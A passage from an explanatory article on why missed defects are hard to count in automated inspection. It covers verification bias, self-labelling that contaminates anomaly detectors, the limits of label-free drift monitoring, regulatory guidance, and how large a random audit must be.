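The biopsies found disease in 55 patients, and the screening test had been abnormal in 50 of them, which suggests a recall (or sensitivity, as doctors call it) of 91 percent. But doctors performed biopsies on 75 percent of the patients with abnormal results and only 10 percent of the others.

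Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it uses the proportions among checked patients to estimate how many unchecked patients have the disease:

estimated cases = patients × (cases found ÷ patients checked)

For abnormal results this gives 100 × 50/75, or about 67 cases, and for normal results 400 × 5/40, or 50 cases. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57 percent. Specificity, the share of healthy people with a normal result, rises from 58 to 91 percent. The test misses many cases but gives few false alarms, while the uncorrected figures suggested the opposite.

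The correction requires checks on some patients with normal results. On a line where people check only flagged parts, the estimate for passed parts is 997,015 × 0/0, which is undefined, so the formula cannot correct the false 100 percent.

Whether a part is checked must also depend only on its test result. If an operator picks out passed parts that look odd, those parts will be defective more often than the rest. Applying their defect rate to all passed parts would underestimate recall.

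Even when both conditions hold, the recall estimate can be very unstable if the checks find few missed cases. In the example with 40 biopsies after normal results, finding two cases gives a corrected recall of 77 percent, finding one gives 87 percent, and finding none gives 100 percent. The estimate would be even less stable for the hypothetical line, where the true recall is 93.8 percent. Its 65 escapes are so rare that a random check of 1,000 passed parts would find none about 94 percent of the time, giving an estimated recall of 100 percent. If the check found one, the estimate would fall to about 50 percent.

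Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real case, a 2003 study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in which only 705 of 6,691 men had a biopsy. The published figures implied that none of the roughly 2,300 men under 60 with PSA below 0.9 nanograms per millilitre had cancer. Using data from a trial that biopsied men whatever their PSA level, Cronin and Vickers estimated that well over 100 of them did. The corrected result had looked good because the study's biopsies had found none of these cancers.

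They advise against corrected estimates for low PSA levels at which no man had a biopsy. The same advice applies to anomaly scores. A factory that checks only parts scoring just under the threshold can estimate how many defects it missed in that band, but not among parts with ordinary scores.

### Whether returns or false rejects fill the gap

Customers and later production stages find some escapes. One returned part with an unfamiliar stain proves that recall is below 100 percent, and an engineer may recognise a new defect type from it. But the factory cannot tell from returns alone how many defective parts escaped, because the number of returns also depends on what share of them came back. Suppose six of the 65 escapes come back. If the factory assumes that half of all escapes return, it will estimate 12 escapes and a recall of 98.8 percent. If it assumes one in 20, it will estimate 120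 escapes and a recall of 89.1 percent.

Medical studies have the same difficulty. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) use deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days as a sign of heart disease that doctors missed. They point out that some missed cases lead to no such event and some events have other causes.

False rejects give engineers labels for good parts as well as defective ones, so engineers could measure how the chance of a defect falls as the score falls and extend the curve below the threshold. This is reasonable for known defects whose scores lie on both sides of the threshold. But the curve would not reveal a new type of defect that scores low for a different reason, as a stain might if it resembles ordinary variation in leather.

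Schubert and colleagues show how badly a model can do on patients without labels. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it with an invasive test, which most patients never have. The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients who had the test. The models predicted which of these patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow, with an AUROC of 74 to 77 percent. Among untested patients, the models' scores predicted serious heart events with an AUROC of 38 to 48 percent, which is worse than guessing.

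The proposed explanation is that doctors also use information the electrocardiogram lacks, such as symptoms and blood tests. A patient with a normal-looking recording usually gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, so among tested patients a normal recording can seem to indicate disease. With the strongest selection in the researchers' simulation, being tested multiplies the odds of invisible disease by about six for patients with the most normal recordings, but does not change them for patients with the most abnormal ones. A model trained only on tested patients learns this pattern, which does not hold for untested patients.

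Models trained on forms of the disease that show up clearly in the recording scored 68 to 71 percent on untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which may not show up at all, scored 31 percent.

The comparison between tested and untested patients is imperfect because the two groups had different outcome measures. The explanation also does not apply to a production line where a threshold alone selects the parts, because the threshold depends only on the image. It could apply where operators also pull parts because a machine sounded wrong. The labels would then include defective parts that look normal, and a model trained on them might associate a normal appearance with defects.

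### Retraining on the system's own verdicts

Missing labels do more harm when engineers use the remaining ones to retrain the system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that one round of retraining on such labels can move a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even if the items never change.

The proof uses a deliberately extreme example, adapted here to inspection. Every part is defective, with nine-tenths in group A and the rest in group B. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises group B's defect score by as much as it lowers group A's. With labels for all parts, the best setting is zero. But the system flags only group B, so only those parts get labels, and every label is "defective". Retraining on these labels pushes the number to its maximum, which gives group A the lowest defect score the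 model can produce.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest preparing for the worst case instead. Engineers set upper and lower limits on the chance that an unlabelled item is positive, and the model minimises the largest error that these limits allow. In simulated lending, this did almost as well as having every label. An engineer might set useful limits for known defects, but would have little basis for setting them for a new type.

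Self-labelling treats every verdict of the system as a correct label, so a part that passes becomes an example of a good part. This is attractive because it needs no human labelling and helps the system adapt to harmless changes in lamps and materials.

An escape can then make similar defects harder to detect. Under the new lamp in the earlier example, a part with a faint stain scored 38 and passed because the engineer had raised the threshold to 42. If PatchCore adds that image to its memory bank, it may store the stained patch. The next similar stain will then have a close neighbour in the bank, and the part may score about 32, like a typical good part. A darker stain that would have scored 45 may also be close enough to the stored patch to pass. Training a classifier on a stained image labelled "good" has a similar effect, because the classifier learns to give stains a lower score.

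The source of the label matters. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, people edited a PatchCore memory bank built from ten verified images. Their corrections closed a median of 66 percent of the gap to a bank built from the full training set, and significantly improved detection for 12 of 15 products without harming the others. The study also warns that a detector tested on images already in its bank can approach a perfect score by memorising them. An engineer who retrains on passed images and then tests on the same images would therefore get a misleadingly good result.

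The risk depends on how common the new defect is. On the hypothetical line, a random sample of 500 images of passed parts would have about a 2 percent chance of including at least one of the 45 escapes of the new type. If the factory added 500 images every week and the defect occurred evenly over the year, the chance would rise to about 69 percent by the end of the year. It would be higher if engineers took their images from one bad batch, or chose unusual-looking ones because these seemed more informative.

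### Experiments with defects among the normal images

Researchers have measured the damage by adding defective images to training sets that should contain only good ones. In *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) made 5 percent of the training images defective. PatchCore stored 1 percent of all patches, but between 16 and 41 percent of the defective ones, depending on the dataset and the network. It kept so many because it repeatedly picks the patch farthest from those it has already chosen, and a defect is often far from everything else. Choosing patches at random did not favour defects.

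In *AD2*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a tenth of the training images defective and measured AUROC on three datasets, including VisA, which covers 12 kinds of product. The table gives the results in percent.

| Detector | MVTec AD | VisA | MVTec LOCO AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.2 | 34.9 | 57.9 |
| SoftPatch | 98.2 | 91.0 | 67.2 |
| EfficientAD | 90.4 | 91.7 | 79.3 |
| AD2 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 86.5 |

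PatchCore scored far below the nearly 99 percent that Liao and colleagues measured with clean training images from MVTec AD. On VisA it did worse than guessing, probably because the defective training images stayed in the test set. A stored defect is at almost zero distance from itself, so it can score lower than a good part. On a production line, the next stain would be similar to the stored one but not identical, so performance should drop less. A tenth is also far more contamination than the hypothetical line would produce, with 65 escapes among almost a million passed parts.

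EfficientAD trains a student network to imitate a teacher network on good images, then flags images where the imitation fails. If the training set includes defects, the student learns to imitate the teacher on those too. Its AUROC on MVTec LOCO AD fell from 90.7 percent with clean training images to 79.3 percent when 10 percent of them were defective and 57.2 percent when 40 percent were. During training, Chen and colleagues' own detector, AD2, reduces the influence of images that differ most from the others. It scored 72.9 percent when 40 percent of the training images were defective.

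SoftPatch filters the patches before PatchCore stores them. *SoftPatch+* (2024) explains that most of a defective image usually looks normal, so the method removes only the suspicious patches. The method worked very well on MVTec AD but poorly on MVTec LOCO AD, which includes logical defects made up of ordinary-looking patches.

Chae and colleagues filter whole images instead. Their method checks how well each image's features match those of the other training images and keeps the half of the images that match best. This removed almost all defective patches from the bank and improved the detector's average accuracy at locating defects by 0.4 to 4.3 points. But keeping 80 percent of the images worked better than keeping half in all 12 comparisons, even though it usually let in more defective patches. The stricter filter had apparently removed useful examples of normal variation.

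*TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in factories that make many products, some of them rarely. A patch from a rare product is as unusual as a patch from a defect, so filters such as SoftPatch remove most of both. Without a filter, PatchCore favours both when it chooses which patches to store. TailedCore recognises rare products from the whole image and stores their patches separately, but it assumes that every image of a rare product is normal. A new defect that changed the look of the whole part might therefore be stored as a rare product.

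These filters can protect a detector from an occasional missed defect. They work less well on a defect that keeps recurring, because its images begin to match one another and no longer look like outliers.

### Popsicle sticks and glass bottles

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) tested self-labelling on images from two real production lines. One system checked the printing on popsicle sticks, and the other looked for broken or upside-down glass bottles in boxes. Both used a classifier trained on about 1,200 human-labelled images. The researchers then collected 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods when the systems were performing badly.

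They compared retraining on all of the system's own labels with retraining on a filtered selection. The filter first removes images for which the classifier has low confidence in its label. It then compares each remaining image with the original training images, using a compressed description of its content and a count of its colours, and removes those that differ too much.

The table shows F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

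| System | Sticks, original images | Sticks, production images | Bottles, original images | Bottles, production images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.2 | 45.8 | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Retrained on all its own labels | 91.7 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Retrained on filtered labels | 88.0 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 79.1 |

Unfiltered self-labelling helped slightly with the sticks but clearly hurt performance on the bottles. The factory could have noticed the fall from 93.3 to 80.2 on the original bottle images, because it had human labels for those. The researchers could see the fall on production images only because they had true labels for them as well.

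Filtering gave better results on production images in both cases. The 14-point gain for the sticks is the largest in the paper, but it came with a 5-point loss on the original images. Abbassi and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that the improvement did not compromise results on those images. They still recommend using the retrained stick model because future sticks will probably resemble the recent ones. They measured the gains on images from the same production period as the retraining images, so the results do not show how well the systems would do later.

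About 37 percent of the wrong stick labels and 17 percent of the wrong bottle labels remained after filtering. The paper also states that less than 9 percent of wrong labels remain, but the figures behind that claim, 8.9 percent for sticks and 5.5 percent for bottles, are shares of all production images. In both cases, about 15 percent of the images used for retraining had a wrong label.

Filtering by confidence alone let through 70 percent of the wrong labels for sticks and 93 percent for bottles, so the classifier assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. Accuracy estimates based on confidence, which some monitoring systems use, have the same weakness.

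Both lines had a new type of defect during these periods. A damaged ink dispenser smudged the sticks, and some bottles had an open mark in the body. The lighting over the bottles had also changed. The classifier labeled the marked bottles almost at random, and the filter discarded most of their images. This made retraining safer, but the system could have learned the new defect from those images.

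A looser filter would not solve this, because it would keep more of the marked bottles but only about half of their labels would be right. Abbassi and colleagues conclude that the system could not learn defects unlike those in its original data, even over repeated rounds, and that it relies on people to verify them. The discarded images would be worth checking, since more than a third of them had a wrong label. They made up 41 percent of the stick images and 63 percent of the bottle images. But a missed defect that looks familiar, and that the classifier labels as good with high confidence, would pass both stages and become a training example.

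### Detectors that learn continually

Some anomaly detectors are meant to adapt as production changes without forgetting what they learned earlier. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, Weatherly and Lin (2026) compared three published detectors of this kind (DNE, IUF and UCAD) with two ordinary ones, PatchCore and EfficientAD. The ordinary detectors used replay, meaning they kept some earlier images and trained on them again. Weatherly and Lin also tested their own design, DINOSaur, which keeps a separate memory bank for each stage of production.

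In one test, the detectors learned the 15 products of MVTec AD one after another. In others, they inspected magnetic tiles over ten stages, with images steadily more distorted in colour or in geometry, as if the camera had moved. The figures are percentages after the last stage.

| Detector | MVTec AD, AUROC | MVTec AD, recall | Colour change, AUROC | Colour change, recall | Geometric change, AUROC |
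|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 50.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 48.0 |
| IUF | 50.8 | 7.4 | 52.1 | 29.4 | 52.5 |
| UCAD | 79.8 | 55.2 | 56.6 | 14.1 | 48.0 |
| EfficientAD with replay | 52.9 | 7.1 | 56.5 | 8.0 | 51.0 |
| PatchCore with replay | 92.5 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| DINOSaur | 96.8 | 99.1 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 51.9 |

None of the three specialised detectors did as well as PatchCore with replay on MVTec AD or under the colour change. Under the geometric change, every detector performed close to chance. DINOSaur's 99.1 percent recall is less impressive given its overall accuracy of 83 percent on MVTec AD, which implies that it also flagged roughly half or more of the good images.

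DNE classed every MVTec AD image as normal. On a line where people check only flagged parts, such a system would send nothing to the reject bin. An empty bin might make somebody suspicious, but if a system missed only a new kind of defect, parts with the old kinds would keep the bin reasonably full.

The test was also easier than self-labelling because, at each stage, the researchers gave every detector images that they already knew to be normal. The results therefore show how well detectors adapt when the examples are trustworthy. A factory that used its own passed parts would have to expect some defects among them, and the benchmark does not measure how much those defects would worsen detection.

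### Model collapse

Generative models, which produce text or images, can develop a related problem called model collapse when they train on their own output. Rare cases disappear first. If a model produces a certain kind of image once in 1,000 times, a random sample of 1,000 of its images has about a 37 percent chance of containing none. A new model trained on that sample may never produce that kind of image, and then later models trained on its output won't either. Keeping the original data in every round of training limits the loss, because that data still contains the rare cases.

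Inspection systems are different because they train on photographs of real parts. A stained part still appears in the images, but with the wrong label. Keeping the original images and their human labels helps here as well, because it preserves examples of defects that people already identified. It doesn't help with new defect types, since the original data contain no examples of them.

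## What monitoring can detect without labels

Even if nobody labels parts, engineers can watch the recorded images, scores and decisions for changes, and add a second model or sensor to compare with the first. This monitoring is cheap and catches many faults, such as failing lamps and bad batches of material. It is poorly suited to detecting a defect as rare as the new one on the hypothetical line, which affects one part in 20,000.

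### A control chart on the reject rate

A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits that it should rarely cross while production is stable. The simplest chart for an inspection system plots the number of parts it flags each day. Engineers take the average from a period when the line ran well and, by convention, set the limits three standard deviations above and below that average.

The hypothetical line makes about 2,740 parts a day. Before the new defect appears, the system flags 2,980 parts a year, or about 8.2 a day. If flags occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, about 2.9. The upper limit is just under 17, so a day with 17 or more flagged parts sets off an alarm. This would happen by chance once or twice a year.

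The chart works well when something makes the system flag far more parts than usual, but it is much worse at detecting missed defects. The lower limit is below zero, so no daily count can cross it. If the system's recall for known defects fell from 98 to 49 percent, it would still flag about 6.8 parts a day, because most flags are false rejects, which would continue. A chart of quarterly totals would show the drop, but by then the system would have passed about 120 extra defective parts. Engineers might also welcome the drop, since fewer rejects can mean that production has improved.

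### Two-sample tests on image features

A two-sample test uses much more of the image than the reject rate does, since the reject rate records only whether each part was rejected. The test compares the features of recent images with those of a reference sample and calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if nothing had changed.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several tests of whether two samples of images differ. Most of the methods first reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers, for instance 32. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the samples on one number at a time. It plots, for each sample, the share of images at or below every possible value, and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Running 32 tests gives 32 chances of a false alarm, so each test has to meet a standard 32 times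 as strict.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell recent images from reference images. If it does better than chance on images it was not trained on, something has changed. Engineers can then look at the images the classifier most confidently classifies as recent, which may reveal what changed.

In their experiments, Rabanser and colleagues got the best results by using the outputs of an already trained classifier as the shortened description. But they altered at least 10 percent of the images whenever they simulated a partial change, and the new defect on the hypothetical line affects only 0.005 percent. They also note that their method detects general changes and cannot be used to tell whether a single image is unusual.

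In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, altering one image in 2,740 can move a curve by at most 0.04 percentage points. When engineers compare two days of production using 32 numbers and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the gap between the two days' curves must reach about 5.1 points to trigger an alarm. That would take roughly 140 altered parts in a day, even if all of them had extreme values. Running this test daily would also allow about 18 false alarms a year, which is too many, and a stricter test would need even more altered parts.

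A change can also be lost when software reduces each image to 32 numbers, because different images can produce the same numbers. If the numbers come from the inspection system's own network, a stain that barely affects the anomaly score may barely affect the test either.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Two-sample tests can detect a change, but they do not estimate how many mistakes the system is making. A simple way to estimate accuracy is to average the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. This average would equal accuracy if answers with 90 percent confidence were right 90 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. Confidence and accuracy usually stop matching when the images change, as happened on the popsicle-stick and bottle lines.

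Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a better estimate called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). It requires one set of labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Engineers use this set to choose a confidence threshold t:

share of labelled images with confidence below t = error rate on labelled images

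They keep t fixed and apply it to new images without labels:

estimated error rate = share of new images with confidence below t

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 60 of 1,000 labelled images. Engineers set the threshold t at 0.82 because 60 of those images have confidence below it. A month later, 900 of 10,000 new images fall below 0.82. The estimated error rate is 9 percent, up from 6.

The 60 images below the threshold may not be the 60 that the classifier got wrong. ATC only matches the two totals and assumes that they will still match after the images change. A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which uses the probabilities of all possible answers and is high when one answer dominates.

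The table compares this variant with two other estimates, average confidence and the share of images on which two separately trained models disagree. For each, it gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after a standard adjustment to the confidences.

| New images | Average confidence | Model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
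| CIFAR-10, artificial changes | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| LIVING-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| NONLIVING-26, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| NONLIVING-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

These are collections of everyday photographs. The rows most relevant to inspection are those for new kinds, where the categories stay the same but the images show kinds of object that were absent from training, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. ATC was the best of the three methods in every row, but its errors on new kinds were 11 to 18 points.

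An estimate of the error rate that is off by even 0.8 percentage points is far too imprecise to reveal the new defect on the hypothetical line. Before the defect appears, the system makes 2,020 mistakes per million parts, nearly all of them false rejects. The defect adds 45 escapes per million, which raises the error rate by 0.0045 points.

Applying ATC only to passed parts would avoid the false rejects, but escapes are so rare among those parts that a labelled sample would probably contain too few to set the threshold.

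### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose a supplier begins to deliver leather with slightly darker patches, and 100 of the next 1,000 parts have one. The system passes all 100 and judges the other 900 correctly. Its accuracy is 100 percent if the patches are harmless, but 90 percent if they are weak spots that will crack.

The images are identical in the two worlds, so the scores, the confidences and the results of any two-sample test are identical too. A method that uses only this information must give the same estimate in both worlds, and that estimate will be wrong by five points or more in at least one of them.

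Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new images without further assumptions, even with perfect knowledge of the original labelled data and of how often each kind of image now appears. The assumptions must specify how likely each new image is to show a defect. Collecting more unlabelled images does not remove the need for them.

Researchers often assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but an image with a given appearance is as likely to show a defect as before. Under label shift, the proportion of defective parts changes, but good and defective parts each look the way they did before. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can give different error rates for the same data.

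In a simplified version of their example, parts look either light or dark, and a system flags the dark ones. In the original 1,000 parts, 90 of the 900 good parts and 80 of the 100 defective parts look dark. Later, the number of dark parts per 1,000 rises from 170 to 240.

| | Original data | Later, under label shift | Later, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark parts | 170 | 240 | 240 |
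| Defective parts | 100 | 200 | 131 |
| False rejects | 90 | 80 | 127 |
| Escapes | 20 | 40 | 18 |

Escapes either double or fall slightly, and the images cannot show which.

A new defect type can violate both the label shift and covariate shift assumptions. It violates label shift because defective parts no longer look the way they did. It violates covariate shift if the new defect looks like a good part, because parts with that appearance are now defective more often than before. Covariate shift also requires every new image to resemble something in the original data, so if the defect looks unlike anything there, the original data give no defect rate for it.

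These methods can still be useful despite the proof. ATC's small errors on several datasets suggest that its assumption holds fairly well for many broad changes in image quality. But engineers need labels or knowledge of the process to tell whether it holds for a particular change.

### A second model or a second sensor

Monitoring can use disagreement between models to estimate accuracy, as in the table above, or to flag individual parts. Flagging is more promising for rare defects because each disagreement identifies a specific part that somebody can examine.

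Comparing two models' outputs to detect errors works only if the models make different mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same images may both have learned to ignore stains, and would then agree that a stained part is good. In one of Garg and colleagues' tests, on product reviews, the disagreement estimate was off by 17.9 points, while average confidence was off by 2.4. Shared mistakes could explain the larger error. Comparing a classifier with an anomaly detector would probably be more useful than comparing two copies of the same classifier, because the two designs miss different things.

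Suppose a second model on the hypothetical line flags 10 of the 45 new-type escapes and 0.1 percent of the good parts that the first model passes. Somebody would have to check about 1,000 extra parts a year, or three a day, to find those 10. That may well be worth doing, but it brings back a human inspector and produces labels. The other 35 escapes would remain hidden because both models passed them.

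A second sensor can detect defects that no analysis of the first camera's images could find. A scale could detect the kit that contains two long screws, because the kit would weigh more than it should, and a camera under the conveyor could show a hole in the bottom of a box. Engineers set a range of acceptable readings for the new sensor and flag any item whose reading falls outside that range, even if the original system passed it.

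A sensor can't detect every defect. A scale, for example, will miss a stain because the stain weighs almost nothing. Engineers also tend to choose sensors to catch defects they already know about. A sensor that measures something quite different, such as weight or electrical resistance, is probably more likely to catch an unknown defect than a second camera pointed at the same surface.

### One part a week

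At 2,740 parts a day, the new defect appears about once a week. It does not appear on roughly 87 percent of days, so the statistics for those days contain no evidence of it.

The next table covers a day when the new defect does appear. It assumes good parts have an average anomaly score of 20 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts about 0.2 percent of them above the threshold of 30. A part with the new defect scores 28 and passes. For comparison, the last column shows a harmless lamp change that adds 12 to every good part's score. The last row applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the score as if it were one of 32 numbers being tested.

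| Daily statistic | Change needed for an alarm | Change from one new defect | Change from the new lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged parts | About 9 more | None | About 1,950 more |
| Average anomaly score | 0.20 | 0.003 | 12 |
| Gap between curves | 5.1 points | At most 0.04 points | About 91 points |

The harmless change sets off every alarm but the defect doesn't set off any. The new defect would have to appear in about 69 parts a day, or 2.5 percent of production, to move the average score enough to set off an alarm.

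Collecting data for longer does not help enough. Averaging the scores of more parts reduces the random variation, but the defect changes the average by only 0.0004. Even with perfectly stable production and an exactly known baseline, it would take nearly 700 years of parts for that difference to reach three standard deviations. Long before then, small harmless changes would shift the average by much more than the defect does.

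The timing of the defects can matter more than their number. If all 50 defective parts came from one bad batch on one day, the average score would rise by 0.15, which is too little to trigger an alarm. The system would flag five of the 50, and the reject chart would have about a one in eight chance of reaching 17. But if the whole batch went through in an hour, an hourly chart of rejects would almost certainly trigger an alarm, because the system normally flags about one part every three hours.

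Drift alarms are suited to broad, sudden failures, such as a failed lamp, a moved camera, a dirty lens or a delivery of the wrong material. They are poor at detecting rare defects confined to a few parts. Whether they detect slow, broad changes can depend on the baseline. Comparing each day's data with a fixed reference sample can reveal a lamp that dims over months, while comparing it with the previous day's may not.

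After a lamp change, engineers also need a new reference sample. If they take it from current production, it may include parts with a new defect. A memory bank built from parts that passed inspection can have the same problem.

### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

Much recent research tries to reduce alarms about harmless changes by measuring how a change affects the model's accuracy. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several of these methods. One, from Amoukou and colleagues (2024), trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors and raises an alarm when the estimated errors increase. An error estimator has to learn from known errors, so it may miss a new kind of error for the same reason the inspection system does. Another method, from Prinster and colleagues (2025), adapts to mild changes in the images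 and raises an alarm for more serious ones.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models instead. It criticises earlier drift tests for reacting to changes that do not reduce accuracy. It proves that its method, D3M, detects a loss of accuracy from a limited number of images, given certain assumptions about the change. This dependence on assumptions is consistent with the result of Garg and colleagues.

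Engineers can also reproduce a change on images that already have labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for real changes in the population and for faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. The two can look the same in the data but affect the model differently. In tests with simulated faults, treating them separately generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

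After a lamp change, an inspection team could similarly alter old labelled images to match the new light and measure recall on them. This would show whether the system still detects known scratches and dents, which would be useful to check before anyone raises the threshold. The test cannot include a defect that nobody has seen.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that still requires some true labels. A second model produces artificial labels for many images, and people label a few. The method compares the two kinds of label on the same images to estimate the error in the artificial ones and correct for it. It then calculates a lower bound on the deployed model's current error rate and raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

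The method limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the data changed. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the method uses true labels from current production. However, the guarantee does not cover missed failures. If the few images that people label contain no example of the new defect, the correction cannot account for it.

### Official guidance

Government guidance covers the shortage of labels but does little to resolve it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers on monitoring AI after deployment. It lists missing ground truth, the difficulty of detecting drift and a lack of trusted standards among the main problems, but does not set a standard that a factory could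 follow. One workshop participant found it unclear what anyone planned to do after detecting an anomaly. The report concentrates on generative AI, though it describes the same concepts as relevant to other systems.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its general advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The draft also recommends that people labelling the data used to build and test a device work without knowing each other's decisions. Factories could sensibly apply the same principle to labels from production by hiding the system's decision from the inspector.

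In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA invited comments until 1 December 2025 on how organisations detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, and on what should trigger a closer evaluation. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the January draft guidance was still unfinished in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year. The FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for views on monitoring them after sale.

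Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale, but many factory inspection systems probably fall outside this rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the original text requires a written monitoring plan and set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the European Commission to supply a template. The Commission later proposed removing the requirement for a harmonised plan, according to a Council of the EU document.

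The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act. Its introductory text says that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. This excludes systems that only handle "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". A camera that checks handbags for stains would therefore not have a safety function, while one that checks brake parts for cracks might.

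The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that the monitoring duties began to apply to high-risk AI covered by certain EU product-safety laws on 2 August 2026. It also reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July with a grace period. Even where Article 72 applies, a factory that monitored only for drift could miss the 45 escapes on the hypothetical line.

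## Random audits, planted defects and field returns

A random audit, in which people check parts drawn by chance, is the most direct way for a factory to get labels for parts that the system passed. When defects are rare, though, the audit has to be very large. Planting known defects takes much less inspection time and customers' returns take none, but neither gives a reliable count of a new defect type.

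### The size of a random audit

The hypothetical line has 65 escapes among 997,015 passed parts, so a passed part drawn at random has a probability p of about 0.0065 percent of being an escape. The chance of finding at least one escape in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 1,000 checks this is 6.3 percent. A 95 percent chance takes about 46,000 checks, or 126 a day.

Those checks might reveal only scratches and dents of the known kinds. The new defect accounts for 45 of the 65 escapes, and it takes about 66,000 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 45.

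Finding one escape is not enough to estimate recall. An audit of 46,000 parts would find three escapes on average. If it found exactly three, the factory would estimate 65 escapes in total, because it had checked about one in 22 passed parts. With such a small count, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 to 190 escapes, so recall could be anywhere between 84 and 99 percent.

The timing of the checks matters too. If the new defect appears about once a week and people check 126 parts a day, they will take nearly six months on average to find the first example, and about 22 will have shipped by then. If all the defective parts come from one bad batch on one day, that day's 126 checks have an almost 90 percent chance of including one. A factory that did all its checks in January would miss a bad batch made in June.

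These figures all hold only if auditors recognise every defect in the items they check. If they miss a quarter of the defects, which is within the range See and colleagues give for complex inspection, the number of checks needed rises from 46,000 to about 61,000.

### When an audit finds nothing

Most small audits of such a line would find no escapes. A clean result still puts an upper limit on the escape rate. The highest rate p that would produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

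(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after finding no defects in 1,000 checks, the factory can be 95 percent confident that the escape rate is below 0.3 percent. At that rate, nearly 3,000 of the passed parts could be defective. The system caught only 985 defective parts, so its recall could be as low as 25 percent.

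| Passed parts checked | Chance of finding any escape | Chance of finding the new type | Lowest likely recall if the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 4% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 28% | 20% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 36% | 77% |
| 46,000 | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| 66,000 | 99% | 95% | 96% |

Showing that recall is at least 98 percent would take about 149,000 checks with no escapes. If auditors notice only three-quarters of the defects they handle, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n. The limit covers only the period of the audit, so last year's clean checks are weak evidence about parts made with a new supplier's material.

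### Checking high-scoring parts more often

Engineers can check fewer parts by concentrating on those more likely to be defective, such as parts that passed with a high anomaly score. Suppose all 45 escapes of the new type are in the top 1 percent of passed parts, which is 9,970 parts. About one in 222 of these has the new defect, so about 660 random checks among them give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 66,000 checks without the score.

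The saving disappears if the score is unrelated to the defect. The 45 escapes are then spread evenly across the scores, and 660 checks among the high scorers have a 3 percent chance of finding at least one, the same as 660 random checks. Even checking all 9,970 high scorers would find none about 64 percent of the time. If a defect makes parts look unusually uniform, those parts could score lower than good ones, and checking high scorers would then be worse than checking at random.

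A sensible audit therefore checks high scorers often and everything else occasionally. The factory can still estimate the total number of escapes if it gives each escape a weight:

estimated escapes = sum of 1/π over the escapes found

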